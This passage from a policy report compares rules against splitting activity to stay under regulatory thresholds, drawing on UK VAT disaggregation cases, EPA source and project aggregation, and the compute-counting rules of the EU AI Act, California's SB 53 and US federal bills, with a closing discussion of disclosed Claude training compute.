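In HMRC's examples, parts of a business are linked financially when one supports another that could not survive alone, or when they share an interest in the proceeds. They are linked economically when they serve the same customers or pursue the same economic aim, and organisationally when they share managers, staff, premises or equipment.

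It also lists arrangements that would make it investigate. In one, separate businesses supply the bed and the breakfast at a guest house. In another, several businesses take turns using the same launderette or ice cream van during the week. The statute covers activities that other people carry on "concurrently or previously", so officials can treat people as one business whether they run parts of it side by side or run it one after another.

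### A car park in Leicester

*Venuebest Ltd v Customs and Excise* (VAT & Duties Tribunals, 2004) concerned a car park with 90 spaces. Venuebest, a VAT-registered company whose only director was Karen Lock, rented spaces by contract, mostly to businesses. Lock and her husband, as a partnership, ran a pay-and-display car park on the same site, with takings apparently below the threshold. This division resembles another on HMRC's list, in which a registered business supplies registered customers and an unregistered one supplies everyone else. Unlike ordinary motorists, business customers can often reclaim the VAT they pay.

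The partnership paid Venuebest £30,000 a year, plus insurance and rates, for whatever spaces Venuebest did not need. When the partnership first came to the site, under an earlier tenant, contract customers had about ten spaces. By 2002 they might have as many as 70, but the partnership's rent did not fall. Both businesses used the same bookkeeper and benefited from the same maintenance man. Venuebest had paid for the partnership's ticket machine.

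The tribunal found that the businesses had all three kinds of link. To decide whether the separation was artificial, it asked whether two unconnected businesses would have agreed to these terms. "No sensible businessman would conceivably enter into an arrangement of that kind," it wrote. It found no special circumstances that might explain the deal. It upheld the direction without making a finding about intention, though it could hardly imagine any motive other than avoiding tax.

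The tribunal's question is close to the economic reality test that Grossberg proposed for steps between related parties. It works well when the terms are as odd as the Locks' rent, but is less useful when the terms are reasonable and the businesses merely look like a single business.

### A hair salon above a beauty salon

In *Francis & Anor v Revenue & Customs* (2006), from the same tribunals, George Francis owned a hair salon on the ground floor of a building in Camberwell, London, and his wife Helen ran a beauty salon in the basement. The salons shared an entrance, a sign, a telephone number, a price list and gift vouchers. In their most recent full reported years, he took £54,395 and she took £50,824, each below the threshold. A tax officer decided that the two salons were one business.

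The tribunal overturned the direction. The couple had separate staff, records and bank accounts. Helen Francis paid her husband rent, and they split the shared bills equally. They had not divided an existing business either. She had opened the beauty salon in 1987, when her sister-in-law owned the hair salon, and her husband took over upstairs only in 1991.

The tribunal held that the parties must have close links of all three kinds, because the EU directive behind the UK law required it. The officer had shown no financial link. She had wrongly thought that each business paid some of the shared bills in full. She had also assumed that the two salons had the same customers, though she could have compared their appointment books. The tribunal gave very little weight to the possibility that customers might see the salons as one business.

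HMRC lost this case even though a tribunal hearing an appeal may cancel a direction only if officials could not reasonably have been satisfied that there were grounds for it. Ross Martin's *Business splitting to avoid VAT* summarises a later case that HMRC also lost, about a husband's café and his wife's restaurant. The businesses shared a website and part of a kitchen, but the tribunal found that they had different customers and that the wife's involvement in the café was minimal.

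These decisions protect couples who simply work near each other. They also show that officials must still prove a lot, even without the intent test. The officer in *Francis* visited the salon three times, interviewed the owners and went through their records, but did not establish the necessary links.

### Directions apply only from their date

A direction takes effect on the day officials make it or on a later day it specifies, under *Value Added Tax Act 1994, Paragraph 2* (1994). Officials made the Venuebest direction on 23 November 2000, for example, and it took effect on 22 December. Once a direction takes effect, the parties count as one taxable person, and each is liable for all the VAT the combined business owes.

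The parties keep what they saved before that date. This is lenient towards people who split a business deliberately. But it makes sense for a rule that can also apply to people with no such plan, because a backdated bill would require them to pay VAT they had never charged their customers.

A business that splits again has less protection. If officials later find another person running part of the same business, they can add that person from the day he or she began trading in it or the day the original direction took effect, whichever is later.

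Officials can also argue that there was only ever one business, because the same person ran both trades all along. In that case they do not need a direction and can backdate the registration by up to 20 years, according to *VAT & Disaggregation* (2019), a note by the accountants Monahans. In *Venuebest*, the officer accepted that the company and the partnership were genuinely separate and that a claim for past tax would have been wrong.

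### Turnover just below the VAT threshold

Economists can see the effect of the VAT threshold in tax records. If the threshold did not influence firms, the number of firms should change smoothly from one band of turnover to the next. An unusual concentration of firms just below the threshold, called bunching, suggests that some are trying to stay below it.

Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, found that firms bunched just below the VAT threshold in UK records from 2004 to 2014, and that almost half of the firms below it had registered voluntarily. A registered firm can reclaim the VAT on its own purchases, and its business customers can often reclaim the VAT it charges them, so registration may cost the firm little or even save it money.

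As the researchers predicted, bunching was associated with low spending on supplies, a high share of sales to consumers and strong competition. Many of the trades HMRC mentions in its guidance, such as hairdressing, taxis and guest houses, sell largely to consumers, so they have good reason to stay below the threshold.

The records do not show how a firm stays below the threshold. A hairdresser might close for the last two weeks of the year, leave some cash sales out of the accounts, or move part of the work into a spouse's business. All three could produce the same reported turnover, though closing is lawful and leaving out sales is fraud. An earlier version of *VAT notches, voluntary registration and bunching* listed opportunities to under-report sales among the factors that might explain bunching.

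Splitting may also leave no trace in such data. When the pub with sales of £120,000 becomes a bar with £70,000 and a kitchen with £50,000, neither is close to the £90,000 threshold. Bunching therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the amount of splitting. To find split businesses, officials need records that link them, such as records of shared owners, addresses or suppliers, or they have to visit businesses in person. The officer in *Francis* found the two salons during a "street sweep", in which her team visited every business that was not registered for VAT.

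## Factory emissions: when separate projects or owners count as one source

Under the US Clean Air Act, a factory or power station faces stricter permit duties once the tons of pollution it could emit in a year pass a threshold. An operator can stay below the threshold by dividing a plant among several owners, or an expansion among several small projects, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a separate aggregation rule for each. These rules are a close precedent for a compute threshold because the regulated quantity is physical, like FLOP, rather than monetary, as in British VAT, and because officials judge control and relatedness without having to prove a motive.

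The EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018) gives the thresholds for a "major" source. Where the air meets national standards, a new plant is major if it could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, or 100 tons if it is one of 28 listed kinds of plant. Where the air fails the standards, the threshold is 100 tons or lower. A company needs a permit before building a major source, and must meet emission limits based on the best available pollution controls or, where the air fails the standards, on the lowest achievable rate. A smaller plant needs at most a minor permit. Title V of the Act also requires sources that could emit 100 tons a year to hold an operating permit that lists their limits and monitoring duties.

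### The three-part test for a single source

Since 1980 the EPA has treated separate pieces of equipment as one source only if they belong to the same industrial grouping, stand on contiguous or adjacent properties, and have the same owner or controller. If they fail any of these conditions, each piece's emissions are counted separately.

The industrial grouping comes from a standard list of industry codes. A facility that mainly supports another takes that facility's code, so a boiler house that mainly serves a paper mill counts as part of the paper industry.

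The EPA wrote the test after a federal appeals court told it in 1979 to group industrial activities by considerations such as nearness and ownership. The agency wanted the result to match a "common sense notion of a plant" and feared that those two conditions alone would group too many activities together. It considered also requiring that the activities work together, but rejected that condition as "highly subjective" and used the industry codes instead. The nearness and ownership conditions have caused more trouble than the codes.

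### Common control and the Meadowbrook letter

For years the EPA considered many factors when judging common control, including shared staff, shared equipment and whether one business depended on another. In some cases it found common control merely because one company could influence how much the other produced.

Meadowbrook Energy planned a plant in Pennsylvania that would turn landfill gas into fuel for the natural gas network. It would pipe the gas from a neighbouring landfill owned by another company, Keystone. The sites touched and had the same industry code, so whether they counted as one source depended only on whether they were under common control. Meadowbrook expected to buy all of Keystone's gas, and Keystone would normally rely on Meadowbrook to dispose of it. But Keystone kept enough flares to burn all the gas itself, and Meadowbrook was looking for other suppliers. Some of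 the EPA's earlier letters supported counting the sites as one source, and others supported counting them as two.

In its reply to Pennsylvania's regulator, the EPA (2018) narrowed the test for control. Control now means "the power or authority of one entity to dictate decisions of the other", rather than just influence them. Only decisions that affect whether air permit rules apply, or whether a company complies with them, count. Even a company that must process everything its supplier produces is independent if it decides for itself how to run its equipment and whether to expand.

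The Meadowbrook test has no ownership threshold like the one in merger law, where owning half of a company's shares counts as control. Even without shared ownership, a contract can create control if it lets one company direct the other's relevant activities. Keystone and Meadowbrook had no such contract, so the EPA advised that they were separate but left the decision to Pennsylvania.

The agency's main argument was that if two companies form one source, an official of one may have to certify that the other has obeyed its permit, and could be criminally liable if the statement is false. Keystone's official had no access to Meadowbrook's equipment, so could not honestly have certified Meadowbrook's compliance. This argument is persuasive for companies that really are independent, but less so for partners that plan one project together and then arrange their contracts so that neither can direct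 the other. In a footnote to the letter, the agency warns against using the new reading to separate a source "artificially", but gives no test for when a separation is artificial.

### *Summit Petroleum* and the meaning of "adjacent"

Summit Petroleum owned a plant in Michigan that removed hydrogen sulfide from natural gas, and about a hundred wells that fed the plant through underground pipes. The wells were scattered over some 43 square miles, from 500 feet to eight miles from the plant. The plant could emit just under 100 tons of sulfur dioxide a year. If officials added the emissions from any one well, the total would pass 100 tons and Summit would need a Title V permit.

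The EPA decided that the plant and wells were adjacent because they were "truly interrelated", reasoning it had used for decades. It had counted a brewery and a related operation the brewery ran on land six miles away as one source, and had done the same for a pumping station and production works 21.5 miles apart across a lake. It had counted two fuel terminals less than a mile apart as separate sources because they did not work together.

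In *Summit Petroleum Corporation v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court rejected this approach by two votes to one. Judge Suhrheinrich wrote that "adjacent" refers to physical nearness, whatever the purpose of the two sites. The EPA had considered and rejected a relatedness test in 1980, so it could not now read one into the word "adjacent". The court told the agency to decide again based on distance, without saying whether eight miles was too far.

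Judge Moore, dissenting, argued that people can judge nearness only in context. Every well supplied only Summit's plant, so officials could see the connection without subtle analysis. If they could look only at distance, they might have to make more than a hundred separate decisions about a single gas field. She also warned that the ruling would let the industry "gerrymander its way out" of regulation by spacing out its wells or leaving the land between them to other owners.

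The majority had the more natural reading of the word, and the EPA could have amended its rule if it wanted a different reading. Instead, in November 2019 it issued *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations* (Idsal, 2019), which, by the EPA's summary, makes physical proximity the only test for every industry except oil and gas, which has separate rules. The National Tribal Air Association's *Fact Sheet on EPA's Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review* (2018) had objected to the draft because sources that officials counted separately would become minor and escape stricter controls.

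### Adding projects together

A company can also split an expansion over time. A change to a plant that is already a major source needs a new major permit only if it passes two tests. First, the project by itself must raise emissions by a "significant" amount, which differs by pollutant. Second, the net increase across the whole plant must also be significant after officials count other increases and decreases over a five-year period. Because officials apply the second test only to projects that pass the first, a company could make one small change after another and never have them added up.

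To prevent this, officials combine related projects at the first step. The EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2009) says they should do so when projects are "substantially related", technically or economically. For example, one project may need the other to work, or may lose much of its benefit without it. New burners on a boiler and the changes to the air supply they require are one project. So are a heater for making a new product and the tank that will store that product. Joint planning, a shared budget and connected equipment all suggest a substantial relationship.

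Two projects are not related merely because both serve the plant's "overall basic purpose", since that test would link almost everything a company does to make a profit. Doing both during the same shutdown is not enough either, because that is when it is cheapest to do many jobs at once.

If three or more years separate two projects, officials may presume that they are unrelated. The EPA reasoned that such projects usually belong to different planning and funding cycles. Evidence can rebut the presumption, as in the notice's example of a company that plans a single programme of improvements with phases in 2009 and 2013. Projects less than three years apart are not presumed to be related, so officials must still show a relationship. The EPA's three-year period can therefore only support treating projects as separate, whereas the EU's two-year window for mergers can lead to deals being combined.

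Suppose a car factory is already a major source, and an increase of 40 tons a year is significant for the pollutant in question. The company carries out four projects:

| Project | Approved | Added tons a year | Counted with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger paint-coating line | March 2026 | 25 | The oven |
| Larger oven to dry the extra output | February 2027 | 20 | The coating line |
| Boiler upgrade for a steam pump elsewhere in the factory | February 2027 | 15 | Nothing |
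| Second extension of the coating line | June 2030 | 30 | Nothing, unless evidence rebuts the presumption |

None of the projects reaches 40 tons alone, although together they add 90. The coating line and the oven are substantially related, so officials add them and get 45 tons, which exceeds the 40-ton threshold in the first step. Officials leave out the boiler upgrade, even though the company did it at the same time as the oven. They also leave out the 2030 extension, which adds 30 tons, because it comes more than three years after the others. But if an engineering study from 2026 shows that the company designed the extension as a later phase of the same expansion, officials would count all three coating projects together, for a total of 75 tons. The study would be evidence that the projects are connected, and officials would not have to show that the company wanted to avoid a permit.

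The period runs from one approval to the next, so a project that takes two years to build may have operated for only one when the presumption begins to apply. Yet the EPA defended the presumption partly by citing three years of independent operation.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected to the policy within weeks, and the EPA suspended it. The group argued that the Act covers "any physical change" that raises emissions, and that several small changes might be one change in the ordinary sense even if they were not substantially related. In 2010 the EPA largely agreed and proposed to revoke the policy. In 2018, under another administration, the agency rejected the argument, noting that the group had given no example of such a case, and put the policy into effect. States that run their own permit programmes issue most major permits, and they may still define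 a project in their own way.

### Predictability, and the gaps it leaves

The case for these tests is that a company needs to know which permit to apply for before it builds. Until 2009 the EPA's policy on projects was spread over many letters, often about plants that companies had already changed. Summit waited almost five years for a decision about its wells and took part in at least 25 conference calls. Checking a map and a contract should take less time than investigating how two businesses affect each other.

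The gain is smaller than it looks because neither "adjacent" nor the power to dictate decisions has a numerical threshold. In 2006 the EPA tried to define precisely when separate projects count as one. It gave up after companies and state officials said the definition would not fit real plants, and accepted that there would still be "gray areas". In 2010 it had found only anecdotal evidence that the older approach confused anyone, but in 2018 it argued that anecdotal evidence still counts as evidence.

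Oddly, the two tests also give different weight to a technical or economic connection. Such a connection is the reason for adding projects together within one source, but it counts for very little between two owners or two distant sites. If the car company builds the drying oven, officials add it to the coating line. But if an independent contractor builds it next door and makes its own decisions about running it, the oven is probably a separate source, even if it dries only the factory's cars.

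An operator can also keep its projects from being counted as one by waiting three years between them and not writing down a plan that covers them all. The EPA expected its presumption against combining projects that far apart to make little difference, because officials had seldom combined them in the past, but it gave no figures. Waiting leaves the company without the extra capacity in the meantime, so how well the presumption works depends on whether the delay costs the company more than the pollution controls would.

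### Power plants for AI data centres

Developers of AI data centres increasingly build their own power plants, and some current disputes over aggregation concern these plants. The EPA has moved to ease other air rules for these developers, but has not changed the tests for counting sources or projects together. In May 2026 it proposed to let developers begin some construction work before they have a permit. Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026) says this would not alter the substantive requirements for equipment that pollutes. In July the EPA stated that its acid rain programme does not cover power plants with no connection to the grid. Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* notes that the agency's new web page for the industry collects its existing guidance on aggregation,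 and that the 2019 reading of "adjacent" remains in effect.

The Albuquerque Journal reported that a company called Acoma had applied for permits for 41 gas turbines for Project Jupiter, a data centre campus in New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI. The turbines were in two groups, east and west. One group would emit 248.9 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and the other 249.97, both just under the threshold of 250. Together they would emit almost 499 tons. A lawyer for the Center for Biological Diversity told KANW (2025), a New Mexico radio station, that the developers had split one project in two to avoid monitoring. Motive would not have settled the matter under the EPA's test, although the figures make the lawyer's claim easy to believe. Both groups had the same applicant and the same kind of equipment, so the dispute would probably have been about whether the two sites were adjacent.

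The developers later replaced the turbines with fuel cells. A draft review by the state's regulator, *Statement of Basis* (Kuhn, 2026), treats the new power plant as one source with 2,275 exhaust stacks and estimates that it would emit less than 250 tons of each pollutant. The plant and the data centre have different owners, but the regulator did not have to decide whether to count them as one source, because the data centre would emit nothing.

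In July 2026 three environmental groups gave notice that they intended to sue two developers, Vantage and VoltaGrid, over a pair of data centre campuses in San Antonio, Texas, with two gas-fired power plants and 151 backup diesel generators. According to WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026), the groups claim that the developers obtained several minor permits for what was really one major source. The law firm warns that developers are most exposed to such claims when a data centre and its power plant share a site, were developed together or depend on each other economically. Under the Meadowbrook letter, however, economic dependence does not establish common control. To win on the EPA's current reading, the groups would need evidence that one company can dictate the other's decisions about its turbines or generators.

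## AI laws: what existing compute thresholds add together

AI laws add up the operations that went into a model, much as air regulators add up the pollution from a plant. Because a model has no physical boundary, legislators have to decide which operations belong to it and which company is responsible for the total. The European Union has published detailed guidance on both points, while California's law deals with them in a few lines. Both the EU and California set thresholds that a model may exceed, rather than caps.

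### The European Union's cumulative count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The model's provider is usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Above the threshold, the provider must evaluate the model, reduce any "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The provider can try to show that the model is not among the most advanced, but must follow the rules in the meantime. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

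The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. According to one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), this includes compute for work meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

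The Commission's approach is close to a relatedness test. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run until the end of its use. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, counts as part of that model. If a provider trains a model in three runs of 4×10^24 FLOP, each starting from the weights of the last, it has one model with a total of 1.2×10^25 FLOP. It makes no difference how long the provider waits between runs, why it waits, or whether it calls the later runs fine-tuning.

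The provider must estimate the total before the large run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider has at most two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is lower, the provider must track its compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the total later passes the threshold. Because estimates have a 30 per cent tolerance, a provider that reports 9×10^24 in good faith may have used as much as 1.17×10^25, which is over the threshold.

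### Synthetic data, merged weights and distillation

Under an annex to the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that trains a model on synthetic data that is not public must count the compute used to generate the data, even though generating it does not directly adjust the model's weights. In the annex's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. It must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10.

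The compute used to generate synthetic data does not count toward the total if the data is publicly accessible, since providers may be unable to tell such data apart from other public data. A provider could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, although its competitors could then use the data too.

AI companies have grounds to object to counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. Generating text means running a model, not training one. The same data may also be used to train several models, and the guidelines do not divide its compute among them, so the same operations could count in full each time. A developer that buys data from another company may not know how large the generating model was or how many samples the seller threw away.

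These measurement problems are real, and the 30 per cent tolerance will not cover all of them. But if the Commission left synthetic data out, a developer could shift much of its effort from training to producing better data, and that effort would not count towards the total.

A provider that merges or averages the weights of several models, or starts from existing weights, must count the compute that went into all those weights. If three organisations each use 4×10^24 FLOP to train copies of one model and then average the results, the combined model has a total of 1.2×10^25 FLOP. The Commission does not have to show that one organisation controls the others.

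A provider still has to be identified. When several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the Commission expects the coordinator to be the provider in most cases, and otherwise the consortium itself. A decentralised project with no coordinator would be harder to fit into either category.

Distillation gets more lenient treatment. A provider does not have to count the compute used to train the "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from. Take the 400-billion-parameter model from the first section, which needed 3.6×10^25 FLOP to train. Its developer uses it to produce 2 trillion tokens of private training data, at about two operations per parameter for each token:

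2 × (4×10^11) × (2×10^12) = 1.6×10^24 FLOP

The developer then trains a model with 40 billion parameters on those tokens:

6 × (4×10^10) × (2×10^12) = 4.8×10^23 FLOP

The smaller model's total is about 2.1×10^24, roughly a fifth of the threshold. That total excludes the 3.6×10^25 that made the model's training data useful.

The guidelines give no reason for this exclusion. It is less worrying if the parent model is on the market, because that model's provider already has duties. A developer that keeps the parent in-house may have no such duties, because the Act's definition leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission does treat internal use as placing a model on the market when that use is essential to a product for other people. It is still unclear whether producing training data for such a product would count.

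The Commission's broad idea of a "model" supports the opposite conclusion. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it difficult to say where a model begins and ends, and it treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model. On that view, a small model that a provider distils from its own large one might inherit the large model's classification, even though the annex leaves the large model's compute out of the sum.

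The annex also lets providers leave out compute used for safety tests, for research that only adds to their engineers' knowledge, and for training auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training.

### Three companies that modify one model

Many companies fine-tune models that other companies developed, and the European Commission did not want all of them to take on a provider's duties. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the compute that went into the original model as an indication of such a change. It expects most fine-tuning to stay below that level.

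Suppose a provider trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Three independent companies then modify it in turn, and each adds 2.5×10^24 FLOP. The table gives the figures in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Company | Compute in the model it receives | One third of that | Compute it adds | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Second | 11.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 14.0 |
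| Third | 14.0 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 16.5 |

The total passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold during the first modification, because anyone who starts from existing weights must include the compute used to produce them. But each of the three companies used less than a third of the original model's compute, so by this measure none is a provider. The first developer's count stays at 9×10^24 FLOP because it covers only work by the developer or on its behalf. The final model took 1.65×10^25 FLOP to produce, well above the threshold, and it is unclear who has to notify the Commission.

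The answer would be easier if the three companies were acting for the original provider. All their work would then count as part of the provider's model, and the provider would have to notify the European Commission as soon as it knew that the total would pass 10^25. The Commission may look at who controls the weights to decide who is modifying a model. For example, a customer that fine-tunes a model through the provider's interface may never hold the weights.

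The guidelines do not settle what happens if one company makes all three modifications, or if the three companies have the same owner. Together, the modifications add 7.5×10^24, more than 80 per cent of the original compute. The purpose of the rule supports adding them up, because that much training should change the model about as much in three steps as in one. But the text refers only to "the modification" and has no equivalent of the OECD's rule on closely related companies.

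The Commission has some discretion even if the companies are independent. The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could decide that a smaller modification was significant enough to make the third company a provider. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, regardless of its training compute.

If a modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the modifier uses a fixed figure instead under the guidelines. If the original model is below the systemic-risk threshold, that figure is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22. The first company's 2.5×10^24 is 75 times that. Oddly, the company would therefore become a provider if the original developer kept its compute secret, but not if the developer published it.

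Nor do the guidelines say whether the "original" in a chain is the first version or the one that each company receives. If it is the one each company receives, every modification raises the allowance for the next. A series of modifications of just under a third each would then increase the total almost as fast as

C_n = C_0 × (4/3)^n

where C_0 is the first version's compute and n the number of modifications. Eight of them would take the total to nearly ten times the starting figure. If the allowance always depended on the first version, eight would take it to less than four times.

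The one-third rule allows small contributions to accumulate, like the 30-day minimum for affiliates on a building site. Under the EU guidelines, however, these contributions still count towards the model's total, though they do not make anyone responsible for it. The Commission says that few modifications may currently reach one third, and that it may change its approach as developers use more compute to modify models.

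### California's count and the question of affiliates

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones.

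A developer that trains one model in three runs of 4×10^25 therefore exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.2×10^26. SB 53 also covers a developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, so the duties can begin during the first run if the other runs are already planned. The state would have to prove that the developer intended to use the compute, but not that it intended to avoid the law. A budget or training schedule could be enough evidence, like the engineering study that links two phases of a factory expansion.

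The law places extra duties on "large" frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million "together with" their affiliates, meaning companies under common control. This prevents a group from avoiding those duties by moving its AI work into a new subsidiary with no sales, similar to Beazer's new partnership, which had no balance sheet. The definitions that deal with compute do not mention affiliates. Courts often assume that legislators who include a phrase in one definition and omit it from another do so deliberately, which suggests that affiliates' compute is not automatically added.

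Three subsidiaries of one group might train the same model in turn, using 4×10^25 FLOP each. The finished model would have used 1.2×10^26 FLOP in total, which meets California's definition of a frontier model regardless of who trained it. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, the required compute, and each subsidiary has used only 40 per cent of it. On that reading, the model would have no frontier developer.

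The state's attorney general would have two good replies. The first is that the last subsidiary must count the "original training run", whoever carried it out. The second is that the parent company used all the compute, because it directed the three subsidiaries. The second reply would work like a common control test, but the attorney general would have to base it on the word "person" rather than on a written rule.

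The first reply could make the definition too broad. If a start-up used 2×10^24 FLOP to fine-tune a model that another company had trained with 9.9×10^25 FLOP, the total would be 1.01×10^26. The start-up would become a frontier developer after contributing about 2 per cent of the compute. The EU's one-third rule protects companies in that position, but the California definition has no similar minimum.

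New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has a similar structure. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, both state laws use revenue only to decide whether a frontier developer is "large". An earlier version of the RAISE Act, which New York legislators passed in June 2025, was stricter about distillation. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

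Both state laws place duties only on developers. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered companies that supply computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws. A supplier may see several training jobs that developers report separately or do not report at all.

CSIS traces the high American thresholds to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but did not explain how to add up operations from separate runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

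### Federal bills

Congress has so far mostly copied California's method of counting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other substantial modification". It counts affiliates only toward its financial thresholds. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

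The spending test is hard to avoid through accounting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the test counts money however a company books it, so it reaches laboratories with little revenue and very high costs. But the test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. If three subsidiaries each stay below 10^26 and nobody adds their compute together, the test does not apply to the group, even if it spends more than $10 billion.

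The July definitions also describe an affiliate as a company that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly, which is probably a drafting mistake.

The bill also defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights. This is a strange definition for counting training compute, since releasing weights uses almost none. A second round of pre-training might not fit the definition, and a developer could argue that it is not fine-tuning either. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from another of the bill's sponsors, supports a broader reading, because it describes the count as the original run plus any later substantial modification. A Commerce Department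 official would have 180 days to write more precise criteria.

None of these definitions resembles Rule 801.90, which lets merger officials disregard a device for avoiding a filing. An official who suspected a group of deliberately splitting its training could not rely on these definitions to treat the pieces as one.

Three newer proposals would give the government more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan draft called the SAFE AI Act would all set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Under the MONITOR Act, developers of advanced models would need approval before release. If a compute threshold decides which models need approval, a mistake in counting compute matters much more than under California's law, because a model wrongly counted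 as below the threshold could be released without the review that might have stopped it.

The SAFE AI Act draft goes further by letting a federal AI testing centre require companies to keep within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input. If the centre limited a company's total compute instead of the compute used for each model, the company would gain nothing by splitting its work into several runs. The centre would still need a rule about affiliates and outside partners. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

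Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had circulated its own bill in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now.

### Claude models below 10^26

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to an OpenAI proposal for limits based on how well a model predicts text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records, with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, who founded Anthropic with Kaplan and others, added that many had used far less,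 the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum post that cites a clarification by McCandlish, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training. Anthropic therefore did not get below 10^26 simply by leaving out those later stages.

If California counts compute the same way, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under SB 53, and the duties that SB 53 attaches to a particular frontier model would not apply to them. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of its largest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that "most" does not rule out the strongest Claude models having used more than 10^26 operations.

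The company's count may differ from a legal one, however. If a developer makes a new model by continuing to train an older one, California's definition includes the older model's compute, so counting only the latest run would give a lower number. The EU guidelines would also add the compute used to generate private synthetic data. The EU threshold is a tenth of California's, so a Claude model can be below California's threshold and well above the EU's.

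The disclosure also limits what any aggregation rule can achieve. Nesov guesses that without the new training methods introduced in 2026, a developer would need about three times as many operations to reach the same capability. With an improvement of that size, the developer of the 1.2×10^26 project in the first section could train an equally capable model in a single run of 4×10^25 operations, instead of splitting the project into three runs. An aggregation rule would make no difference, because there would be no other runs to add.

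BackslashN sees this as very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large amounts of compute. Nesov is less pessimistic, since the most dangerous abilities may still require more than 10^26. Nesov's figures are estimates from outside Anthropic, but the company's disclosure alone shows that a 10^26 threshold no longer covers every frontier model.

A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold. The EU Commission can adjust its threshold as algorithms improve, and can designate a model that falls below it. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, officials could only raise the American threshold. They would have to review it at least every two years, but only to decide whether an increase was warranted. An increase-only rule might have suited a period in which ordinary models were growing past 10^26, but it is a poor fit now that leading models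 can stay below that number.

Lowering the threshold would bring in more developers, including some that use old or inefficient methods and produce models that are not especially capable. Legislators could instead use measures other than compute. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a paper on these thresholds by the law firm Cravath, lists benchmark scores, revenue and user numbers among the alternatives. Anthropic favours tests of a model's final capabilities and of its ability to escape monitoring, together with a measure of how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Splitting the training would not change the finished model's test results, but a regulator can run such tests only once there is a model to examine.

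Kaplan's data also weakens Heim and Koessler's 2024 recommendation to count only pre-training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, and warns that a limit on pre-training alone could encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning. California and the EU avoid this problem by counting both kinds of training.

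### Compute used after training

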